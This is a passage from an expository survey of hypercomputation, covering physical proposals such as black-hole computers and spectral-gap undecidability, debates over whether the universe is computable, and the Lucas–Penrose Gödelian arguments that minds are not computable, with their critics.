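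To give k answers, the weight would also have to be correct to about one part in 4ᵏ. The best atomic clocks are accurate to roughly one part in 10¹⁸, and a weight that exact would give answers for about thirty programs. Cooper (2006), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, quotes Davis's view that a usable physical version of a non-computable function "would require a revolutionary new physical theory", and that the limits of measurement would make such a theory impossible to verify. Cooper grants that Davis might well be right, but thinks a better understanding of how physical processes compute could change that.

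Noise removes all the extra power. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that with even a tiny amount of random noise in their activities, networks of this kind can reliably do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape. A year later Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the output can reliably depend only on a limited number of the most recent inputs. Noise blurs neighbouring values together, so each unit has only finitely many distinguishable activities, and the distant digits of r are lost.

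These theorems also rule out ordinary Turing-machine power, because a network with a fixed number of units can store a long tape only in the digits of a few numbers. A digital computer also has noisy parts, but it stores each bit with a wide margin for error and can add memory when needed. The theorems therefore count against machines that depend on infinitely exact quantities, but not against the usual idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory.

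### An endless computation near a black hole

A computer could exceed a Turing machine without infinite speed or infinite precision if it ran forever and an observer could learn the outcome in finite time. General relativity seems to allow this, because clocks on different paths through spacetime run at different rates. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, one path lasts forever by its own clock. An observer on another path reaches, after a finite time, a moment by which a signal sent from any point on the endless path could have arrived.

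Copeland and Shagrir describe a design by István Németi and his collaborators in Budapest that uses a slowly rotating black hole. To find out whether a machine m halts on input n, an observer writes down 0, sends the question to a computer on Earth and travels towards the hole. The computer runs m on n and sends one signal to the observer if m halts. As the observer nears the hole, clocks on Earth run faster and faster relative to the observer's own, without any upper limit. Within a finite time on the observer's clock, an infinite amount of time passes for the computer. If a signal has arrived by then, the observer changes the 0 to 1. If none has, m never halts on n.

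The final state is also less of a problem for this design. Each of the computer's steps takes an ordinary amount of time, and the answer depends only on whether the observer receives a signal, not on what the computer is doing "after" an endless run. Hogarth showed that any question in the arithmetical hierarchy could be settled in suitable spacetimes with many regions of this kind.

The proposers describe their machine as "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles" and suggest that people might build one some day. Copeland and Shagrir call this highly controversial, although they think relativistic computers are closer to being realistic than other proposals. One worry is that the hole's gravity would stretch the observer to death. Németi answers that the hole's rotation counteracts this if the observer chooses the right path, and that the observer could then come out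 unharmed and use the result. Very large black holes, like those at the centres of galaxies, also stretch an approaching observer less than small ones do.

Radiation is a more serious obstacle. An observer who receives the whole future of the outside universe in a short time also receives all its light in that time, and each ray arrives with more energy than the one before. The computer sends only one signal and could make it fainter the later it has to send it, but starlight and other radiation would still fall into the hole. In 1990 Eric Poisson and Werner Israel calculated that such radiation would make the gravitational field grow without limit at the hole's inner horizon, where the observer should learn the answer. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved in 2017 that spacetime continues, in a weak mathematical sense, past the inner horizon of a slightly disturbed rotating hole, but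 their proof leaves open whether an observer could cross it intact.

If m never halts, the computer on Earth must run for ever, possibly with more and more memory, in a universe where usable energy seems to be running out. Black holes should also slowly evaporate, though one could perhaps be sustained by feeding it matter. The design is particularly vulnerable to breakdowns because the observer takes the absence of a signal to mean that m never halts. If the computer fails after 10⁵⁰ years, the observer will reach that conclusion even though m might have halted later. Davis, whom Cooper also quotes on this proposal, thought the theoretical question interesting but doubted that the relevant physics would be enough to make an actual device possible.

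### Random bits

Unlike exact weights and endless computations, random bits are easy to obtain if quantum mechanics is right that some events happen by chance. A device that printed them for ever would almost certainly produce a non-computable sequence. Continuous randomness has the same effect. Brownian motion is the jittery movement of a particle struck repeatedly by molecules, and Potgieter cites a result by Willem Fouché that, with probability one, no program can approximate the positions in an idealised path of this kind.

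But the device gives no control over which sequence it prints. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a source of fair random bits does not let a machine compute any new function. Suppose a machine that tosses coins answers every question correctly with a probability above one half. An ordinary program can go through all the possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, and add up the probability of each answer. It stops when the total for one answer passes one half. That answer must be right, so the program computes the same function without random bits.

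A biased coin is an exception if its probability of heads is a non-computable number. The digits of that number might encode the answers to the halting problem, and someone could estimate it more and more closely by tossing the coin repeatedly. But the answers would already be in the coin, as they were in Siegelmann and Sontag's weights, and extracting them would be very slow. Finding k binary digits takes about 4ᵏ tosses, which is more than 10⁶⁰ for a hundred digits.

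### The wave equation

All of these machines are inventions. A more striking example of non-computable behaviour comes from an equation that physicists already use. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, which describes sound among other things, can turn a computable starting state into a non-computable wave.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Suppose a wave starts at rest and its strength f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. If the wave travels at speed 1, its strength at the centre at time t is

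f(t) + t f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. The strength at the centre therefore depends on how steep the starting wave was, and a function can be computable even though its slope is not. To build such a function, assign each program p a distance r(p), and put a tiny ripple there if and only if p halts. Let f be 0 at r(p) with a slope of 2⁻ᵖ, but make the ripple narrower, and therefore lower, the longer p takes to halt. A program can calculate f to any accuracy by running finitely many programs for a limited time, because the ripples it has missed are too low to matter. Yet the slope at r(p) is 2⁻ᵖ if p halts and 0 if it never does. Someone who measured the wave at the centre at time r(p) could read off which.

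The theorem is correct, but nobody could prepare this starting state. The ripple for a program that halts after 47 million steps would be narrower than 2^(−47,000,000) of a unit, and matter has no structure on that scale. An approximate copy would not work, because two waves can have almost the same strength everywhere but quite different slopes. *Goedel and Physics* links the non-computable solutions to starting data that are not very smooth. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the wave stays computable if the description of the starting state must also specify the slopes.

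Copeland and Shagrir regard it as an open question whether starting states like Pour-El and Richards's are physically possible. If they are, the bold physical Church–Turing thesis is false. The modest thesis would be unaffected, because a spreading wave is not a computing system in the relevant sense.

### The spectral gap

Physicists regularly try to determine whether real materials have a spectral gap, a difference in energy between a material's lowest-energy state (the ground state) and the next state up. The gap determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures, and phase transitions occur where it vanishes. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no program can decide, from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles, whether a material has a gap.

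Cubitt and colleagues model materials as square grids of L by L particles with the same interactions everywhere, so at most three finite matrices describe each material. A material is gapped if, for every large enough L, it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive amount. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuum as L grows without limit. Some materials are neither, but they designed theirs so that each is one or the other.

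For every whole number n, "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" constructs a material that is gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n and gapless if it doesn't. The digits of a parameter in the material's interactions encode n. The ground state records every step of a computation in quantum superposition, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman. A quantum procedure first reads n from the interactions, and the universal machine then runs on n. An extra interaction gives the halting state a little more energy.

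With only one copy of the computation, that extra energy would shrink toward zero as the grid grew. Cubitt and colleagues therefore added a layer of tiles based on a non-repeating pattern by Raphael Robinson, which contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4. A separate copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, every square large enough to contain the whole run adds a small amount of energy, and the total increases with the size of the grid. They then combined this material with a standard gapless one, so that the difference in energy determines whether the combined material has a gap of size 1.

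Even a large sample of one of these materials may look gapless, until a gap suddenly appears at a certain larger size. No program can compute that size from the interactions, so the usual method of simulating larger and larger samples and extrapolating must fail in some cases.

Building the material for n and measuring its gap would not provide a halting oracle, because every actual sample is finite, and a program can calculate the energies of a finite grid to any accuracy. The undecidable question is about what happens as the grid grows without limit. Finding the gap would show that the machine halts, but if the experimenter finds none, a larger sample might still have one. Like someone watching a program run, the experimenter does not know whether to keep waiting.

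Undecidable questions about physical systems commonly concern the unlimited future rather than a particular time. Copeland and Shagrir cite two examples from Itamar Pitowsky: "Is the solar system stable?" and whether a given motion is periodic. Quanta Magazine (2025) presents undecidability as a limit on prediction beyond chaos, one that would apply even to a demon with perfect knowledge of a system's present state. The demon could still work out the state of such a system at any chosen time, but could not answer every question about its whole endless future. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) surveys results of this type from the 1980s onwards, many of the recent ones connected with quantum information.

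It is also uncertain whether any real material resembles the ones in the proof. Cubitt and colleagues described their models as "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of internal states, and the researchers did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. A later theorem extended the result to one-dimensional chains of particles, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that an arbitrarily small extra term makes the gap problem for these chains decidable.

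In the chains, special marker particles divide the material into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the computation. Each marker adds an energy of exactly 1/2, and each segment lowers the energy by very slightly more than 1/2. The construction depends on this small excess, which shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If each marker adds slightly more energy, 1/2 + ε, then ε is larger than the excess for every segment above a certain length. Programs that need a longer segment to halt then have no effect on the gap. This critical length can be computed from ε, so checking finitely many chains is enough to decide whether there is a gap.

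This does not show that every small change would have the same effect. The question is still open in two dimensions, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think the rigid pattern of tiles makes it unlikely that anything so simple would work there.

### Does undecidability rule out a computable universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from results like these. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, they argue that no purely algorithmic theory can capture the universe and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

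Faizal and colleagues treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with a finite or at least mechanically listable set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. Such a theory must be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements in its language have no proof. They take these statements to correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Since the facts are real, they argue, something in nature must go beyond the axioms and rules. They represent it by an external "truth predicate", a list of truths that no program could generate, and cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and similar results as evidence for it. A simulation would have to be a program, so it would leave these truths out.

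The main objection is that this confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can still calculate the next generation, because that step doesn't require the answer. According to Redden, a universe that no program could simulate would have to rely on the solution to an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found evidence that ours does.

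The Game of Life is also a direct counterexample to the claim that no program can simulate a world with unprovable truths. It is itself a simple program, yet some of its patterns run for ever although a given set of axioms cannot prove that they do. The rules and the starting position alone determine what is true of each pattern.

Other steps in the argument are weak. If a black hole has finitely many possible microscopic states, as its finite entropy suggests, then a program can list them all, and a simulation can be given the actual one in its starting data. Faizal and colleagues also appeal to a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which they take to mean that every sentence above a certain Kolmogorov complexity is undecidable within the theory. The theorem limits proofs that particular strings are complex, not proofs of complex sentences in general. A sentence stating that a long random string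 equals itself has high complexity but can be proved in one line.

Redden's comment wrongly attributes the lack of working hypercomputers to the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis concerns only what a human clerk can calculate, so it cannot rule out anything in physics. Redden's objection doesn't depend on this claim. It shows that undecidable questions about the universe are not evidence that the universe is uncomputable, but it doesn't show that the universe is computable.

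Khan's *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026), published in the same journal as the original paper, praised the paper and asked Faizal, Krauss and colleagues to make clear that the non-algorithmic element belongs to nature and not just to human minds. They agreed in a published reply (2026), writing that nature itself contains truths no algorithm can capture, whether or not anyone ever discovers them. They did not mention Redden or explain why there could not be unprovable truths about a computable process. Their original paper had supported the idea of non-algorithmic understanding with an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths beyond the reach of any formal system.

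## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not computable

The best-known argument that human thought exceeds computation, and the one that Faizal and colleagues borrowed, rests on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas set it out in 1961. Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If the argument works, no program could prove exactly the theorems that mathematicians can, let alone reproduce the thinking behind them. Most logicians who have examined it believe it fails, and the effort to find exactly where has produced precise results about what a machine could know about itself.

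### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

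Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic is complete. Gödel's proof assumed something slightly stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel gave a code number to every formula and every sequence of formulas. "Sequence m is a proof of formula n" then becomes a relation between numbers, which a program can check and arithmetic can express. He used this coding to construct a formula G which states that no number is the code of a proof of G. If the system proved G, that proof would have a code number, and the system could prove by calculation that the number codes a proof of G. It would then prove both G and its negation. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since G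 states that it has no proof, G is true.

The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be formalized within the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Both G and the statement that a system is consistent amount to the claim that some program never halts. For consistency, the program lists the system's theorems one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. Most of the debate about minds concerns such statements. True statements that a program halts cause no difficulty, since running the program proves them.

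### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorems refute mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of the mind. His reasoning has six steps:

1. A mechanical model of the mind is one definite machine, and the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. The machine can do simple arithmetic, because minds can.
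3. The machine is consistent, because minds are.
4. By Gödel's theorem, there is a formula G that the machine cannot produce as true.
5. A mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
6. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of it.

The same steps apply to any machine a mechanist might propose. Turing had considered an argument of this kind in 1950 and remarked that it defeats only one machine at a time, and that other machines might answer correctly. Lucas replied that the mechanist needs a single machine that does everything a mind does, so one failure is enough. He was right about the logic, because a mind might outdo each machine without outdoing them all at once, just as every number has a greater one though no number is greater than all the others.

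Step 5 is the weak one, because a person must know that the machine is consistent to assert G outright. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. His example adds the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain program never halts. If it is false, the program halts, and its finite run gives a proof in Peano arithmetic that the hypothesis is false, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Nobody knew in 2018 which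 was the case. The proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that the system is consistent, but Gödel's reasoning alone could not have shown this. Someone who could tell whether *any* given system is consistent would have the power of a halting oracle, and the argument cannot assume that people have this power, because that is what it is trying to prove.

### Adding "arithmetic is consistent" to arithmetic

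In some cases people clearly can take the step Lucas describes. Nearly all mathematicians think the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians can therefore add a new axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The enlarged system, PA₁, proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the original could not, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA₁ as an axiom gives PA₂, and so on.

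A short program can do this too. Given the axioms of any system in the series, it prints the axioms of the next. It can also print the axioms of PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on together. The combined system, PA_ω, proves that each of them is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Adding its consistency as an axiom gives PA_ω+1, and the process starts again. Here ω is the first position after all the whole numbers in the ordinals, a numbering that continues through ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + ω and beyond.

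Lucas discussed a machine with a "Goedelizing operator" that automatically adds each successive Gödel formula to its axioms. He argued that a mind could take the operator into account and find a formula that this machine cannot prove. The mind could do this if it knew that the machine was consistent. But another program could also take the operator into account, so the question is whether people can continue this process through the ordinals further than any program can.

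Turing investigated this repeated addition of axioms in his 1939 paper on ordinals. A program that continues the process needs a finite notation for each stage. The notation for a stage like ω is a program that lists earlier stages leading up to it. Adding the next axiom is then mechanical, but no program can decide whether a given program is such a notation. That problem lies beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

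Turing nevertheless proved that every true never-halts statement has a proof at some stage with the position ω + 1. The way his proof works shows why this does not get round Gödel's theorem. For a program p that never halts, the proof uses a program e that lists the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while running p alongside, one step per stage. If p ever halted, e would list the stage that comes after e itself. Because p never halts, e lists only the whole-number stages, so it is a genuine notation for ω.

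The system at the next stage, e + 1, can prove that p never halts. If p halted, the system at e would contain all the axioms at e + 1, including the axiom that the system at e is consistent. The system at e would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. This contradicts that axiom, so p never halts.

The proof is valid but useless, because nobody can know that e is a genuine notation without already knowing that p never halts. Turing himself observed that someone who proved Fermat's last theorem this way would really be assuming it when they accepted the notation. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that with a stronger principle than consistency, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage, but the same difficulty arises.

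In the 1939 paper, Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning. Ingenuity consists of arranging statements, figures or symbols so that these judgements are easy to make. Some mathematicians had hoped to replace intuition with fixed rules, but Gödel's theorem showed that no set of rules could do so completely. Turing's system uses intuition only to judge that a given notation is genuine.

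Turing did not claim that people can make this judgement correctly in every case, and there is no evidence that they can. Mathematicians show that a notation is genuine by giving a proof, which some stronger formal system contains. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, suggests that if the mind is a formal system, its limit would lie somewhere in making such judgements. People would follow the process through many stages, but seeing that their own method was valid would be like taking one more step that was just too complex for them.

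### Contradictions and mistakes

Lucas knew that his argument needed human beings to be consistent. People contradict themselves, and Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that they are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every formula, including its own G, so Gödel's theorem would then give minds no advantage. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that people withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict, and will not assert just anything.

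This shows that people don't behave like a system that has found a contradiction and deduced everything from it, but their principles could still contain one. The logician Gottlob Frege worked for years with a system that contained a contradiction, until Bertrand Russell pointed it out to him in 1902. Lucas acknowledged that early set theory also turned out to be inconsistent, and said that we are resolved to repair such faults whenever they appear. That policy is sensible, but someone can follow it without knowing whether any contradictions remain, and step 5 requires that knowledge.

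Turing had already suggested a different answer to the argument in his 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought the theorems come close to proving this, but do not show how intelligent a machine could be if it were allowed to make mistakes.

The guessing program for the halting problem eventually settles on every true statement that a program never halts, including the Gödel sentences of all consistent formal systems, although nobody can tell when such an answer is final. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because it applies only to systems that never withdraw a theorem.

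Lucas was right that even fallible machines have limits. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) proves a version of Gödel's theorem for systems that may assert a statement, withdraw it and eventually settle. Suppose a program of this kind could reproduce everything human mathematics will ever settle on, and that these conclusions satisfy a strengthened form of consistency. Then there is a true statement of arithmetic that human mathematics will never settle on. Allowing mistakes moves the limit to more complicated statements but does not remove it. This does not establish Lucas's conclusion, because he would again have to show that people can recognise that true statement.

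In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that mathematicians make mistakes but said they can correct them. His argument concerns what people can perceive in principle, and he asked how purely computational beings could aim for a standard of correctness that is beyond computation. He also warned that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound.

The guessing program partly answers his question. It is only a few lines long, yet its answers approach a standard that no program can meet outright. Turing's reply doesn't imply that mathematics is fundamentally unsound. Ordinary proofs could be as reliable as everyone thinks, even if people misjudge very remote cases, such as whether a system as complicated as their own brains is consistent.

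### A machine that cannot identify its own program

Even if human reasoning is consistent once its mistakes are removed, a person might not be able to recognise their own Gödel sentence as true. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) imagines a machine called Maud. By Gödel's theorem, neither Maud nor Lucas can derive Maud's Gödel sentence, G, from Maud's axioms. Lucas can offer an informal argument for G, but the theorem does not prevent a machine from producing informal arguments too, as long as it does not count them as proofs.

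Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument with more care. He showed that a person cannot consistently hold all three of the following about any machine W:

- I can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove.
- W can prove everything I can prove.

Since I can prove only truths, and know this, I can use the second assumption to prove that W is consistent. By the third assumption, W can prove this too. But W includes arithmetic, so by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent, and by the second assumption I am inconsistent too.

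Lucas would give up the third assumption, but one can equally well keep it and give up one of the others. I might be a machine whose program is too complicated for me ever to prove that it is mine, or even that it is reliable. Benacerraf concluded that my nature would then prevent me from obeying Socrates's instruction to know myself.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he had never meant to give a direct proof. His argument is "a schema of disproof", which applies once a mechanist has proposed a particular machine. But Lucas cannot tell that a machine is consistent just because the mechanist has named it. If the mechanist assured him that it was, he could accept the machine's Gödel sentence, but he would be relying on information from outside his own reasoning. Chalmers points out that no contradiction would arise if a formal system were also given the information that it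 is consistent from an outside source.

Penrose's 1989 version tries to rule out a program that people cannot identify:

1. If mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm, they all follow the same one or equivalent ones, because they can convince each other of their results.
2. Mathematical proofs reduce to simple, obvious steps, so mathematicians could come to know this algorithm and see that it is sound, meaning that it never endorses a falsehood.
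3. They could then construct its Gödel sentence and see that it is true, although the algorithm cannot establish it.
4. So mathematicians do not decide what is true by following an algorithm.

The second premise does not follow from the simplicity of proofs, because the brain processes that make each step obvious to a mathematician may be very complicated. Chalmers notes that a program simulating a whole brain would not look like a neat set of axioms and rules. An equivalent formal system exists, but its rules might be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

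Koellner describes results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson that make this precise. The results concern an idealised mathematician who can prove every logical truth and everything that follows from what they can already prove. This mathematician never proves a falsehood, and whenever they can prove something, they can also prove that they can prove it. These abilities are far beyond any real person's, since most logical truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants these powers because they should make it easier to show that the mathematician is not a machine.

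| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Compatible with the assumptions? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine has exactly the same mathematical output | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mathematician can prove that some such machine exists | Yes | Carlson |
| The mathematician can prove, of one particular machine, that it has the same output | No | Reinhardt |

The idealised mathematician could therefore know that they were a machine, but could not prove which one. It follows that no argument from these assumptions can prove that the mathematician is not a machine, although this does not show that anyone is one. Koellner finds no further assumptions in Lucas or in Penrose's early work that would help.

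By 1994 Penrose had reduced his first conclusion to the more cautious claim that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers and Koellner both accept this, and Gödel had reached much the same conclusion in 1951. Penrose admits it is logically possible that mathematicians use an algorithm that people could not know to be sound, but he finds this very implausible. The algorithm would have to settle questions far beyond standard set theory. Those questions were of no use to our ancestors, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced it. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computable capacity for understanding.

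This is a reasonable question about evolution, but it does not support Penrose's alternative. Solving non-computable problems was no more useful to our ancestors than doing advanced set theory. If selection could favour a general capacity that later turned out to be good for mathematics, that capacity could just as well be computable.

Penrose also argues that an unknowable algorithm could not come from engineering. People who built a robot mathematician would know the procedures they had used to train it, even if the finished robot was too complicated to understand. They could, in principle, use those procedures to construct a formal system containing all the robot's theorems. But they could know which program lists the theorems without knowing that the theorems are all true. Penrose tried to solve this problem with his new argument, also from 1994.

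### Penrose's new argument

In the restatement that Penrose gave in 1996, F is a formal system that supposedly contains every method of proof that human beings could in principle use and trust completely. "I am F" is short for the claim that F does contain them all. A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. The system F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, is then sound too.
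3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just deduced that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains everything that I can deduce from that assumption. So F′ can prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The soundness of F follows from the supposition that F is mine, so nobody has to examine F to establish it. Chalmers thought that this argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier arguments and that most critics had overlooked it. He eventually traced the problem to the claim that I know my own methods are sound.

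Using an idea of Daryl McCullough's, Chalmers showed that this claim causes trouble by itself. Consider any reasoner, whether computable or not, that can do basic arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs. Assume that:

- whenever it can assert a statement, it can also assert that it believes the statement;
- it knows that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by one simple step of logic;
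- it knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it;
- it asserts, with complete certainty, that its beliefs are consistent.

Gödel's technique gives a sentence S equivalent to "this reasoner does not believe S". The reasoner can work out that if it believed S, it would believe both that it believed S and that it did not, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner is certain that its beliefs are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S, which makes its beliefs inconsistent.

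A non-computable mind with the same certainty about itself would reach the same contradiction, because the derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a machine. Penrose therefore cannot conclude that the supposition "I am F" is the source of the contradiction.

Penrose responded by restricting the argument to never-halts statements, meaning statements that a particular computation never halts. He described a system that uses an oracle to assert exactly the true statements of this kind. The system can privately be certain that all its assertions are true without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence about its own beliefs is not a never-halts statement, so the system does not have to assert it.

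The example shows that complete self-trust is possible for an oracle. The difficulty remains for a computable reasoner that knows its own program, because "this program never prints S" is a never-halts statement. Penrose could welcome this, since he wants to show that computable reasoners cannot trust themselves as mathematicians do. His argument then depends on the kind of trust mathematicians have. They have excellent grounds for confidence in their methods, but a machine could have such grounds too. Penrose needs the confidence to count as a proof and to cover everything a mathematician could deduce from "I am F", including deductions that use that confidence. Chalmers's result gives good reason to doubt that any reasoner could have confidence of this kind.

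The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone except Penrose can believe it without error, but that does not make their minds non-computable. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerns methods that all mathematicians share rather than one person's beliefs. That is a fair objection to Moravec's sentence, but "no mathematician can correctly believe this sentence" raises the same difficulty for the shared methods.

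Feferman, who had his own doubts about computational accounts of the mind, also found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), he pointed out that Penrose had mistaken a property stronger than consistency for a never-halts statement. Penrose accepted the correction and replaced the property with ordinary consistency, which did not affect his argument.

The new argument has proved difficult to write out in full because it has to apply the words "true" and "provable" to "I am F", which is itself a claim about what is provable and true. Without restrictions, using "true" in this way leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), Shapiro found that without restrictions the premises are inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that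 a mechanist can reject.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, analysed Penrose's second argument in DTK, a system designed to avoid the paradoxes. He found the argument invalid in DTK because two steps apply rules about truth and provability to statements that, in his view, have no determinate truth value. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan instead interpret these statements in terms of arithmetical formulas alone, which makes both steps legitimate, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive.

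Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's new argument. He does construct a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, though he considers that argument intuitively implausible. Penrose's conclusion can therefore be derived formally, but only from principles about truth and provability that a mechanist need not accept.

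### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems in a 1951 lecture, and called it a "mathematically established fact". He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", or both are true.

A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation built from whole numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. The equation x² = 2, for example, has none. De Mol and colleagues describe a conjecture by Martin Davis which implies that every program has a corresponding equation of this kind that has a solution exactly if the program halts. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of the conjecture in 1970, so the statement that a given program never halts is equivalent to the statement that some equation has no whole-number solution. A problem is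 absolutely unsolvable if human mathematicians could never settle it by proof, even with unlimited time.

Gödel's disjunction follows from his second incompleteness theorem. Suppose the first alternative is false, so that some machine produces exactly the statements that idealised human mathematicians could prove. All those statements are true, so the machine is consistent. The theorem then implies that the machine cannot produce the statement of its own consistency. Idealised mathematicians therefore cannot prove that statement either, and they cannot refute it because it is true. It is therefore absolutely unsolvable, which is the second alternative.

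Lucas and Penrose claim to have proved the first alternative. Gödel believed it too, and thought that human reason could in principle solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he had proved either claim. He hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about truth and provability would one day make a proof possible. But Koellner showed that in DTK the disjunction is provable while neither alternative can be proved or refuted. Adding stronger principles about provability does not change this, and Koellner sees reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not help. The same results also prevent mechanists from proving that the mind is a machine.

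Gödel regarded the brain as a finite machine, so he took the first alternative to imply that the mind is more than the brain. Penrose, who thinks that the brain produces the mind, concludes instead that the brain must use some non-computable physics.

The proof of the disjunction assumes that there is a definite collection of statements that idealised mathematicians could prove, all of them true. Real mathematicians prove only finitely many statements and sometimes make mistakes. Defining what they could prove given unlimited time would require settling which new axioms they would accept after a million years of further thought, and nothing known about human beings determines that. Koellner suspects that the idealisation is unjustified and adopts it only for the sake of argument.

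The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to Penrose that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets, yet they can still infer laws of motion. The reply is fair, but it replaces a mathematical proof with an inference from evidence. Astronomers favor the theory that better explains their observations, so Penrose would have to show that a non-computable account of mathematicians explains their work better than a computable one.

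## The argument from what mathematicians achieve

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has argued since the 1990s that people hypercompute. He argues from what people could conceivably do and from what mathematicians have done, rather than from Gödel's theorem, as Lucas and Penrose do. *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (Bringsjord and Arkoudas, 2004) describes their Gödelian arguments as fatally flawed.

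### From possible to actual

The 2004 paper argues that human minds are hypercomputers because it is mathematically possible for them to be. *Hyperminds*, a chapter of Apostolos Syropoulos's 2008 book on hypercomputation, sets out the steps of the argument, in which U is a particular universal Turing machine.

1. For every Turing machine there is some input i such that the machine cannot possibly determine whether U halts on i.
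2. Suppose that every person is a Turing machine.
3. Then for every person there is some input i such that the person cannot possibly determine whether U halts on i.
4. But for every person and every input, it is logically possible that the person determines whether U halts on it.
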